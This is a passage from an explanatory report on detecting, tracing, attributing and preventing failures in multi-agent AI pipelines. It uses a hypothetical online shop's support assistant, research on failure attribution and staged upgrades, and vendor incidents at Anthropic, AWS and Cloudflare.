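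Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same problem with a real detector. The detector compares the activations inside an agent's language model (the numbers the model computes as it works) with those from successful runs, and rates a run as more suspicious the more they differ. When it flagged 10% of good runs, 25% of its alarms were right if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. It also needs access to the model's internals. Another language model, asked whether each run had succeeded, did no better than chance and labeled 99% of the runs failures.

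Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to choose which runs people review. This makes sense for the shop too, because employees would find 75 bad answers among the 570 flagged ones, compared with about six among 570 picked at random.

The shop's gate is much better at detecting a sudden change in the whole pipeline. It normally flags 5.7% of answers. If a faulty re-indexing made 20% of the answers bad, it would flag 19%. If the shop raises an alarm when the gate flags at least 15 answers in a batch of 100, fewer than one in 1,000 batches would cause a false alarm, and the fault would trigger an alarm in its first full batch about 88% of the time. With 100 answers a day, the shop would probably know within a day or two. This works only for faults that affect many requests. A small routing fault like Anthropic's in early August 2025 would hardly change the overall rate.

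### Following a request across agents

After an alarm, the search for the responsible component usually starts with a trace. A trace contains a record, called a span, for each operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. A span normally includes the operation's start time, duration and status, and details such as the name of the model.

Spans are hard to link when they come from components that run as separate programs. Seyedghorban and colleagues explain that the sending agent attaches the trace's identity to its message, and the receiving agent reads it and adds its own spans to the same trace. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, defines common names for the details recorded in spans so that different tools can read them. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool also records the sender, the receiver and a short fingerprint of each message's content. If the fingerprint differs between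 sending and receiving, the message changed on the way.

For a wrong refund in the online shop, a trace could show which writing model the router chose, which passages the retriever returned and what the checking agent received, but only if the developers had decided to record those details. In the nine-day failure, it would have been useful to record which model embedded the question and which embedded the documents. A program that compared the two names could have found the fault on the first request.

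### Diagnosing a fault from its trace

Agent traces are long, which is a reason to have a language model read them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They injected ten types of fault into five applications, including a database assistant and a book writer. They ran each combination of fault and application on five inputs and added 25 runs without a fault, for a total of 275 traces. They then removed every sign of the injection and asked five language models what had gone wrong and where.

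The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the traces that had one to find, and both the type and the component in 22%. The table shows how often the right fault was among its top three guesses, for seven of the ten types.

| Fault | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 |
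| A call to another agent times out | 23 |
| A tool takes about 15 seconds longer | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | 2 |
| A guardrail approves a request it should block | 1 |
| An oversized response fills up the model's input | 0 |

The model did well when the trace contained an explicit error. A guardrail that wrongly approves a request leaves the same record as one that rightly approves it, so the trace alone may not be enough to detect the mistake. For repeated calls, though, the compact traces the models read included a count of identical calls, which a simple rule could have checked. Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test such rules, which would need less compute than a language model and might well find more of the repeated calls and long delays.

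The compact version used one line per span. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens and a maximum of about 638,000. Reading the full traces cost 8.6 times as much with DeepSeek and was slightly less accurate.

Showing a model a normal run of the same input helped with some faults. With this comparison, Qwen3-14B found the oversized responses 55 percentage points more often and the slow tools 35 points more often. The comparison didn't help with the guardrail fault, and it made corrupted tool outputs slightly harder to identify. A team could keep one normal trace for each common type of request, but live requests rarely match a saved one exactly.

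These figures may understate what current models can do, because the study included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. DeepSeek changed its first guess in 48% of cases when the researchers ran it again, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

### Finding the agent and step to blame

Many failures occur without an injected fault. One agent makes a mistake, others build on it, and the team fails at its task. The usual goal is then to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published Who&When, a dataset of such failures from 127 teams of agents, with labels for the responsible agent and step. Their best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

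Accuracy has improved a lot since then, mostly on short runs. The table gives the highest scores for any method in two papers from the second half of 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues) and *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang). In some of the Who&When tests, the model also received the correct answer to the task.

| Test set | Runs | Average steps | Right agent | Right step |
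|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams built by software | 126 | 8.7 | 71% | 55% |
| Who&When, teams built by hand | 58 | 51.6 | 72% | 36% |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 156 | 54% | 24% |

A method that points to a step close to the failure can still help an engineer. Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled step in 84% of the runs by software-built teams. But a range of three steps either way covers most of a run of fewer than nine steps. On the long runs in LongRCA, the best method came within five steps in only 36% of cases.

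Part of the progress comes from organising the trace better. Bakish and colleagues have a model build a graph showing which steps reused earlier work, then trace the error backwards through the graph while checking the original log. With Claude Opus 5, this raised step accuracy to 55.2%, compared with 46.4% for reading the raw log. The gain is 11 runs out of 125, so its exact size is uncertain. Luo and colleagues start from the final result and follow the handoffs back, giving the model full details only of the steps that seem relevant. On LongRCA, this was more accurate than reading the whole trace and used less than half as many tokens.

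Tracing information to its source doesn't show which agent got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidential birthplaces that are furthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The paper's method therefore also checks whether each agent used its source faithfully. These checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over source tracing alone.

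Injected errors are much easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro*, a larger test set, contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators injected an error into successful runs and kept those that then failed. With one agent framework, Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of the runs with injected errors but in only 31.0% of natural failures. Length explains some of the difference, since accuracy on the injected errors fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. A tool that does well on injected errors may still perform poorly on a company's own failures.

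High scores can also come from the way people label failures. On three sets of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif identified the failing step correctly 67%, 88% and 96% of the time by always choosing the last one. Most of the agents in these runs had given up, and the labels put the error where they stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them. For the others, the question of which step caused the failure may not have a good answer.

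This trick works less well on Who&When. Always blaming the first step is right for about 16% of the runs by software-built teams, so a score of 55% reflects real ability to find the faulty step. The 14.2% score from 2025 was about what this rule would score.

Luo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies as faulty would make the failed runs succeed. A team can check this by correcting the suspected step and rerunning everything after it several times. If the task still fails, the real cause is probably elsewhere, or there is more than one.

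### How a small change grows

Traces can also reveal where a pipeline is fragile before it fails. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, compare pairs of runs to see how a change in one component's output affects the next. For components i and j, where j uses the output of i, the sensitivity is the average of

(change in j's output) / (change in i's output).

The measure of change depends on the type of output. For a category, it is 0 if the two runs agree and 1 if they don't. For a set of documents, it is the share of documents from the two runs combined that appear in only one of them. For text, it is one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Changes tend to grow at a link if its sensitivity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

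Multiplying the sensitivities of the links along a path estimates how much a change at the start affects the end. In one production pipeline, the sensitivity was 0.857 from a message classifier to a planner and 1.069 from the planner to the writing model. The product is 0.916, close to the 0.879 that Nilayam and Nayak measured over the whole path. In another pipeline, changes in a planning model's output grew ninefold at the step that reorders search results. The writing model then reduced them to about a third, leaving them three times their original size.

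The evidence for multiplying is still limited. Nilayam and Nayak report the comparison for only two pairs of components. In the second pair, changes could travel by three routes but the product accounted for only one, so the close match may be partly luck.

An average can also hide rare but large effects. The link from a query rewriter to document search had an average sensitivity of 1.13 but a median of only 0.65. Most changes shrank, but a few grew as much as sevenfold, sometimes because a single different word made the search return different documents. A change can also send the pipeline down another path, such as skipping the search altogether. When Nilayam and Nayak altered the rewriter's output, no runs switched paths for changes below about 0.25, but 37.5% did for changes above that. They tested few small changes, so the true threshold may be lower.

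These measurements can help a team decide which components to retest after replacing one. They go out of date after a large change to a model, prompt or index.

QUIVER measures how much an output changes, not whether it gets worse. If a reply's refund deadline changes from 30 days to 14, the text is almost the same, but some customers will lose refunds they are owed. A completely reworded reply with the right deadline would count as a much larger change and do no harm.

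## What the cases share and how to test a whole pipeline

The table compares ten failures in which the system performed badly even though its components seemed to work well. Three come from experiments or simulations and seven from live services. The table leaves out ChatGPT's broken switch because OpenAI published too little about it.

| Failure | Change or trigger | What looked good alone | What linked the parts | First sign | Duration | What ended it |
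|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection in *Fixes That Fail* | New depth model | Lower disparity error | Detectors used its output | Detectors' scores | Experiment only | Keeping the old model |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Routing bug, then a load-balancing change | Evaluations of the models | Router and long-context servers | User complaints | 30 days, longer on some platforms | Corrected routing |
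| Claude Code, effort setting | Lower default | Shorter waits | Product setting and model | User complaints | 34 days | Restoring the old default |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Clean-up of idle sessions | Code reviews and tests | Conversation history | User complaints | 15 days | Bug fix |
| Claude Code, word limits | New line in the prompt | First set of evaluations | Other lines in the prompt | Broader evaluations | 4 days | Removing the line |
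| Mismatched embeddings, reported by Paul and Nandy | Re-indexing with a new model | Speed, errors and uptime | Comparison of questions with documents | User complaint | 9 days | Not reported |
| Retry storm, simulated by Farahbakhsh and colleagues | Surge of requests | Requests processed per step | Retries and the server's queue | Growing backlog | No natural end | Longer gaps between retries |
| Overloaded agent server | Ten-minute surge | Utilisation, queue length and memory use | Shared cache | Slow sessions | Over an hour | Ending the extra sessions, in a similar test |
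| Amazon, October 2025 | Delayed update and a clean-up | Check that the plan was new | Shared address records | Alarms | Over 14 hours | Manual repairs and less incoming work |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | Successful database query | Feature file on every server | Errors, then an automated test | 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | An old file and a restart |

### How the failures differ

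The five silent failures in live products lasted between 4 and 34 days, while both cloud outages ended within a day. User complaints were the first sign of four of the silent failures, and Anthropic found the fifth, the word limits, while investigating complaints. Seven cases are too few to show how long such failures typically last, especially since companies mostly describe the ones that users noticed. But the pattern is a good reason not to rely on error alarms after a change that could lower quality.

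A single request can reveal a mismatch, as in the nine-day failure. A feedback loop needs load and time to develop, so sending one request at a time would not have started the simulated retry storm. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) independently describes lasting slowdowns on agent servers, so those in Lu and colleagues' experiments are less likely to have been a quirk of one test server.

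Rollback (restoring the old version) fixed the problems with the effort setting and the word limits, but it may not end a metastable failure. If a faulty update starts a retry storm, going back to the old version doesn't clear the queue. Amazon had to do more than restore the missing addresses, because EC2 stayed stuck afterward.

### Replacing one component of the support assistant

Suppose the online shop wants a newer embedding model for its retriever. It could proceed as follows:

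1. Map everything that uses the retriever's output or depends on its settings.
2. Pin the version of every component, which means naming an exact version instead of accepting whatever is current.
3. Run the old and new retrievers side by side on real requests, but send customers only the old version's replies. Engineers call this shadow running.
4. Score whole tasks, such as refund problems resolved correctly.
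5. Release the new retriever to a small share of customers, then to more.
6. Change nothing else in the meantime.
7. Keep the old version ready, and practise switching back.

The map would show that questions and stored documents need the same embedding model, and that both the writing model and the checking agent read the retrieved passages. It should also list limits that suit only the old model, such as the similarity threshold in a quality gate. A map misses dependencies that nobody knows about. *RAGAL* (2026), which describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency, reports that tuning a shared embedding model for one subject can silently make it worse at related ones.

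Pinning keeps a vendor's update from arriving in the middle of the test. It also lets a pipeline check its parts at startup and stop if they don't match. Fischer and colleagues' research assistant, for example, compares the length of the embedding model's vectors with that of the vectors in the index. Both models in the nine-day failure produced vectors of the same length, so the shop should compare the models' names too. Default settings also need pinning. In *RAGAL*, an unset limit on prompt length caused the software to cut off the start of every long prompt for weeks, and the results looked like those of a weak model. Pinning can't prevent changes that leave a model's name the same, such as the misrouting of Claude requests.

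Shadow running tests the new retriever on real customer questions. The shop should feed the retriever's passages to copies of the writing model and the checking agent, and have the payment tool record refunds without paying them. This works best for the first reply in a conversation. After that, customers are responding to the old version's answers, so the test can't show how they would have reacted to the new version's. Shadow running also adds load. If the shop's servers normally run at 60% of capacity, copying every request would take them to 120%, while copying one in ten would take them to 66%.

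Whole-task scores are useful because a component's reputation can be a poor guide. In *RAGAL*, three newer embedding models failed to beat the old one on the agency's own documents. Fischer and colleagues compared three language models on 199 questions. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored highest, at 40.7%, though its lead was within the normal variation between runs. In the full assistant it scored lowest, at 56.3% against about 87% for the two Qwen models, a gap about ten times that variation.

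A small set of whole tasks can catch obvious faults quickly. Before deploying a change to the harness, Fischer and colleagues run 18 hand-written cases through the full pipeline and check that the right tools run and forbidden ones don't. But 18 randomly chosen cases would have a 40% chance of missing a fault that affects one request in 20. A pipeline can also run the right tools and still give a wrong answer. *RAGAL* recommends replaying real incidents, so the shop should add every past mistake to its tests.

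The scoring can be faulty. When Fischer and colleagues first measured how well answers matched their sources, three runs across two models showed no benefit from the harness. The logs had left out some of the passages the assistant read, and repeating the test didn't reveal the problem because every run had the same gap. With complete logs, the share of supported claims was about twice as high with the harness as with simple retrieval on both Qwen models.

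A staged release shows how customers react. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version and compare the two groups. Detecting small losses takes many more conversations than a small release provides. Problems that depend on total load can also appear only late in the release. Suppose the new retriever returns so much text that conversations double in length, and the server's cache has room for 1.5 times the current total. With 10% of customers on the new version, the total grows by only 10% and still fits. The cache overflows once more than 50% of customers are on the new version.

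Changing one thing at a time avoids the confusion caused by Anthropic's overlapping changes to Claude Code. Some parts, such as the embedding model and the index, have to change together, and the shop should treat these as one change. The rule can also miss components that are worth adopting only as a pair, so the shop has to test those together.

The shop must keep adding new help pages to the old index during the release, or switching back could restore last year's refund policy. Switching back also can't undo refunds that the assistant has already paid. Fault experiments like those of Zhou and colleagues can check whether the switch works when messages get lost, but the shop should also practise recovering from an overload that has already taken hold. Researchers can overlook this too. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* points out that the evaluation of CONCUR, a system that can pause and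 resume agents, didn't measure recovery from an established collapse.

### A staged procedure on a simulated robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a similar procedure on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a replaceable module, and a new version has to pass four checks:

- **Interface:** the rest of the system can still call it.
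- **Policy:** the existing safety rules cover what it can do.
- **Behaviour:** its runs don't show a harmful change, such as more retries or rule violations.
- **Recovery:** the system can still stop it safely or return to the old version.

The full procedure has seven stages: registration, the four checks, isolated tests in a sandbox, shadow running, activation, monitoring, and rollback with a record of what happened. Two versions can't control one arm at once, so the shadow version runs in a parallel simulator.

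The initial checks stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. Qin and colleagues then ran a six-round series of upgrades 15 times. By the last round, the rate of unsafe activations was 60% with immediate replacement and zero with the full procedure.

Making upgrades safer also reduced their benefit. The arm succeeded at 65.5% of tasks with no upgrades, 72.9% with immediate replacement and 67.4% with the full procedure. Qin and colleagues say the procedure preserves most of the benefit, but by these figures it preserved about a quarter. Success rates varied a lot between runs, so the true share is uncertain. In another test, the procedure caught every faulty version but seems to have rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The paper labels these figures false acceptances, which can't be right if no faulty version got through.

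The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed individual stages.

| Removed | Faulty versions caught | Unsafe activations | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 0% | 79.6% |
| Sandbox tests | 58.3% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| Shadow running | 66.7% | 6.2% | 74.1% |
| Recovery check | 70.8% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| Monitoring | 62.5% | 10.4% | 52.1% |
| Rollback | 75.0% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
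| All but the interface and policy checks | 50.0% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Everything (immediate replacement) | 0% | 40.0% | – |

Without rollback, the system detected as many faulty versions as before but could rarely restore the previous version. In Qin and colleagues' figures, removing the sandbox did more damage than removing monitoring on five of six measures, although they call the loss of monitoring the most damaging. Shadow running was still useful because it was the only test that revealed unstable retries.

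Only the first and last rows are measurements, from five runs each, which is why the last shows 40% unsafe activations instead of 60%. The other rows are estimates, based on the full procedure's logs, of what would have happened without each stage. They leave out any effect that removing one stage would have on the others. It's also unclear how the version with only interface and policy checks could have 41.7% successful rollbacks when it had no rollback stage.

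The planted faults matched the four kinds of checks, so unfamiliar faults would probably be harder to catch. The study is reasonable evidence that the stages catch different faults, but weak evidence about how much each would help a language-model pipeline.

### When strict interfaces are enough

Whole-pipeline tests are slow and expensive. An alternative is to define exactly what each component may pass to the next, then test each component against that definition. In Paul and Nandy's experiment, strict data types prevented most integration failures. If the types worked as well in live use, they would still prevent only about 15% of all the incidents Paul and Nandy collected. In 22% of those incidents, an output had the right format but the wrong meaning.

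An interface can include some of what the data means, such as which model made each embedding. If every help page listed the dates its policy applied, the shop could automatically reject last year's deadline. Labels like these would not show that the writing model had got the current policy wrong.

Qin and colleagues give an example of a new gripping skill that uses 40% more force and skips an optional alignment check. The force is still within the limit, so every action passes the safety rules. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the system can no longer recover properly from a failure.

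Interfaces are enough when a program can tell from a message and its labels whether the next component can safely use it. They may also be enough when a new component should return exactly what the old one did. If the shop moves its orders to a faster database, it can compare the two databases' answers, though it should still test them under load. A new writing model needs whole-task tests because comparing its wording with the old model's wouldn't show which replies are right.

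These tests need to cover only the combinations that customers could get. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) tested 24 pairings of language and embedding models with 3,000 questions each, or 72,000 runs, and found 21,633 failures. If the shop's router uses two writing models and a third takes over during outages, the shop has to test the old and new retrievers with all three. At 3,000 questions each, those six combinations take 18,000 runs.

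When several components may change, the shop should first test the pairs most likely to interact, such as the retriever and the writing model, or components that share a server. Testing the router with the retriever can probably wait. Levy and colleagues used pairwise tests to measure how retrieval techniques interact.

Small tests can also reduce the number of large ones. Suppose an optimizer proposes 20 retriever settings. Testing all of them and the current setting on 1,000 tasks each takes 21,000 runs. The shop could instead test the 20 on 50 tasks each, then test the best two and the current setting on 1,000 new tasks each, for a total of 4,000 runs. The second test needs new tasks because the winners of the first probably owed some of their scores to luck. The small test may also reject the best setting, so the shop saves money but may end up with a worse retriever.

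### When the parts belong to different companies

The shop might rent its writing models from one company, reach them through another company's router and store its index with a third. Each vendor can test its own part but usually can't see the shop's whole assistant. When the shop tests the assistant, it can't see what has changed inside the rented parts.

It makes sense for the shop to answer to a customer for a wrong refund, because it chose the combination of components and can check the result. Vendors should be responsible for leaving fixed versions unchanged and for announcing changes. Whether the shop can recover its losses from a vendor will depend partly on their contract.

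Vendors announce some deliberate changes when they make them. For example, Anthropic explained Claude Code's lower effort setting in a dialog. Vendors report unintended changes later. In 2025, Anthropic opened an incident about Claude's output quality in early September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. On 12 September it said it had found the causes and deployed mitigations.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks, and argues that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed account weeks later. The word "silently" is unfair in the case of the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced. The broader criticism is reasonable, since a vendor can say it is investigating complaints before it knows the cause. Anthropic later reset subscribers' usage limits,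 which replaced some of their lost allowance but didn't fix any bad code.

Reports after an incident are more useful for preventing the next one. AWS promises to publish a summary after failures with a broad and significant impact. The summary covers the scope, contributing factors and planned remedies, and stays available for at least five years. A fault that slightly worsens a small share of answers would probably not lead to a summary.

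The shop can watch for unannounced changes by sending each rented model the same 100 requests with known answers every day. If a model normally gets 90 right, an alarm at 84 or fewer would catch a fall to 80% on the first day about 87% of the time and would give roughly one false alarm a month. It would usually miss a fall to 89%. The requests have to take the same route as customers' messages, or they could miss a routing fault.

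The shop also needs to know about the software around a rented model. Anthropic's three changes in spring 2026 affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, so a pipeline that called Claude directly would have been unaffected. Because Anthropic released the fixes in numbered versions of Claude Code, pinning the surrounding software as well as the model might have prevented some of the trouble.

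An outage can also reach people who have no dealings with the company that caused it. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, Amazon's failure in October 2025 took down the messaging service Signal for hours. Companies that depend on a failed vendor may have to make changes in a hurry. After Cloudflare's outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. If the shop switches to another writing model in an emergency, it skips most of the replacement procedure. It can prepare by putting the substitute through that procedure beforehand and setting a date to review any emergency switch.
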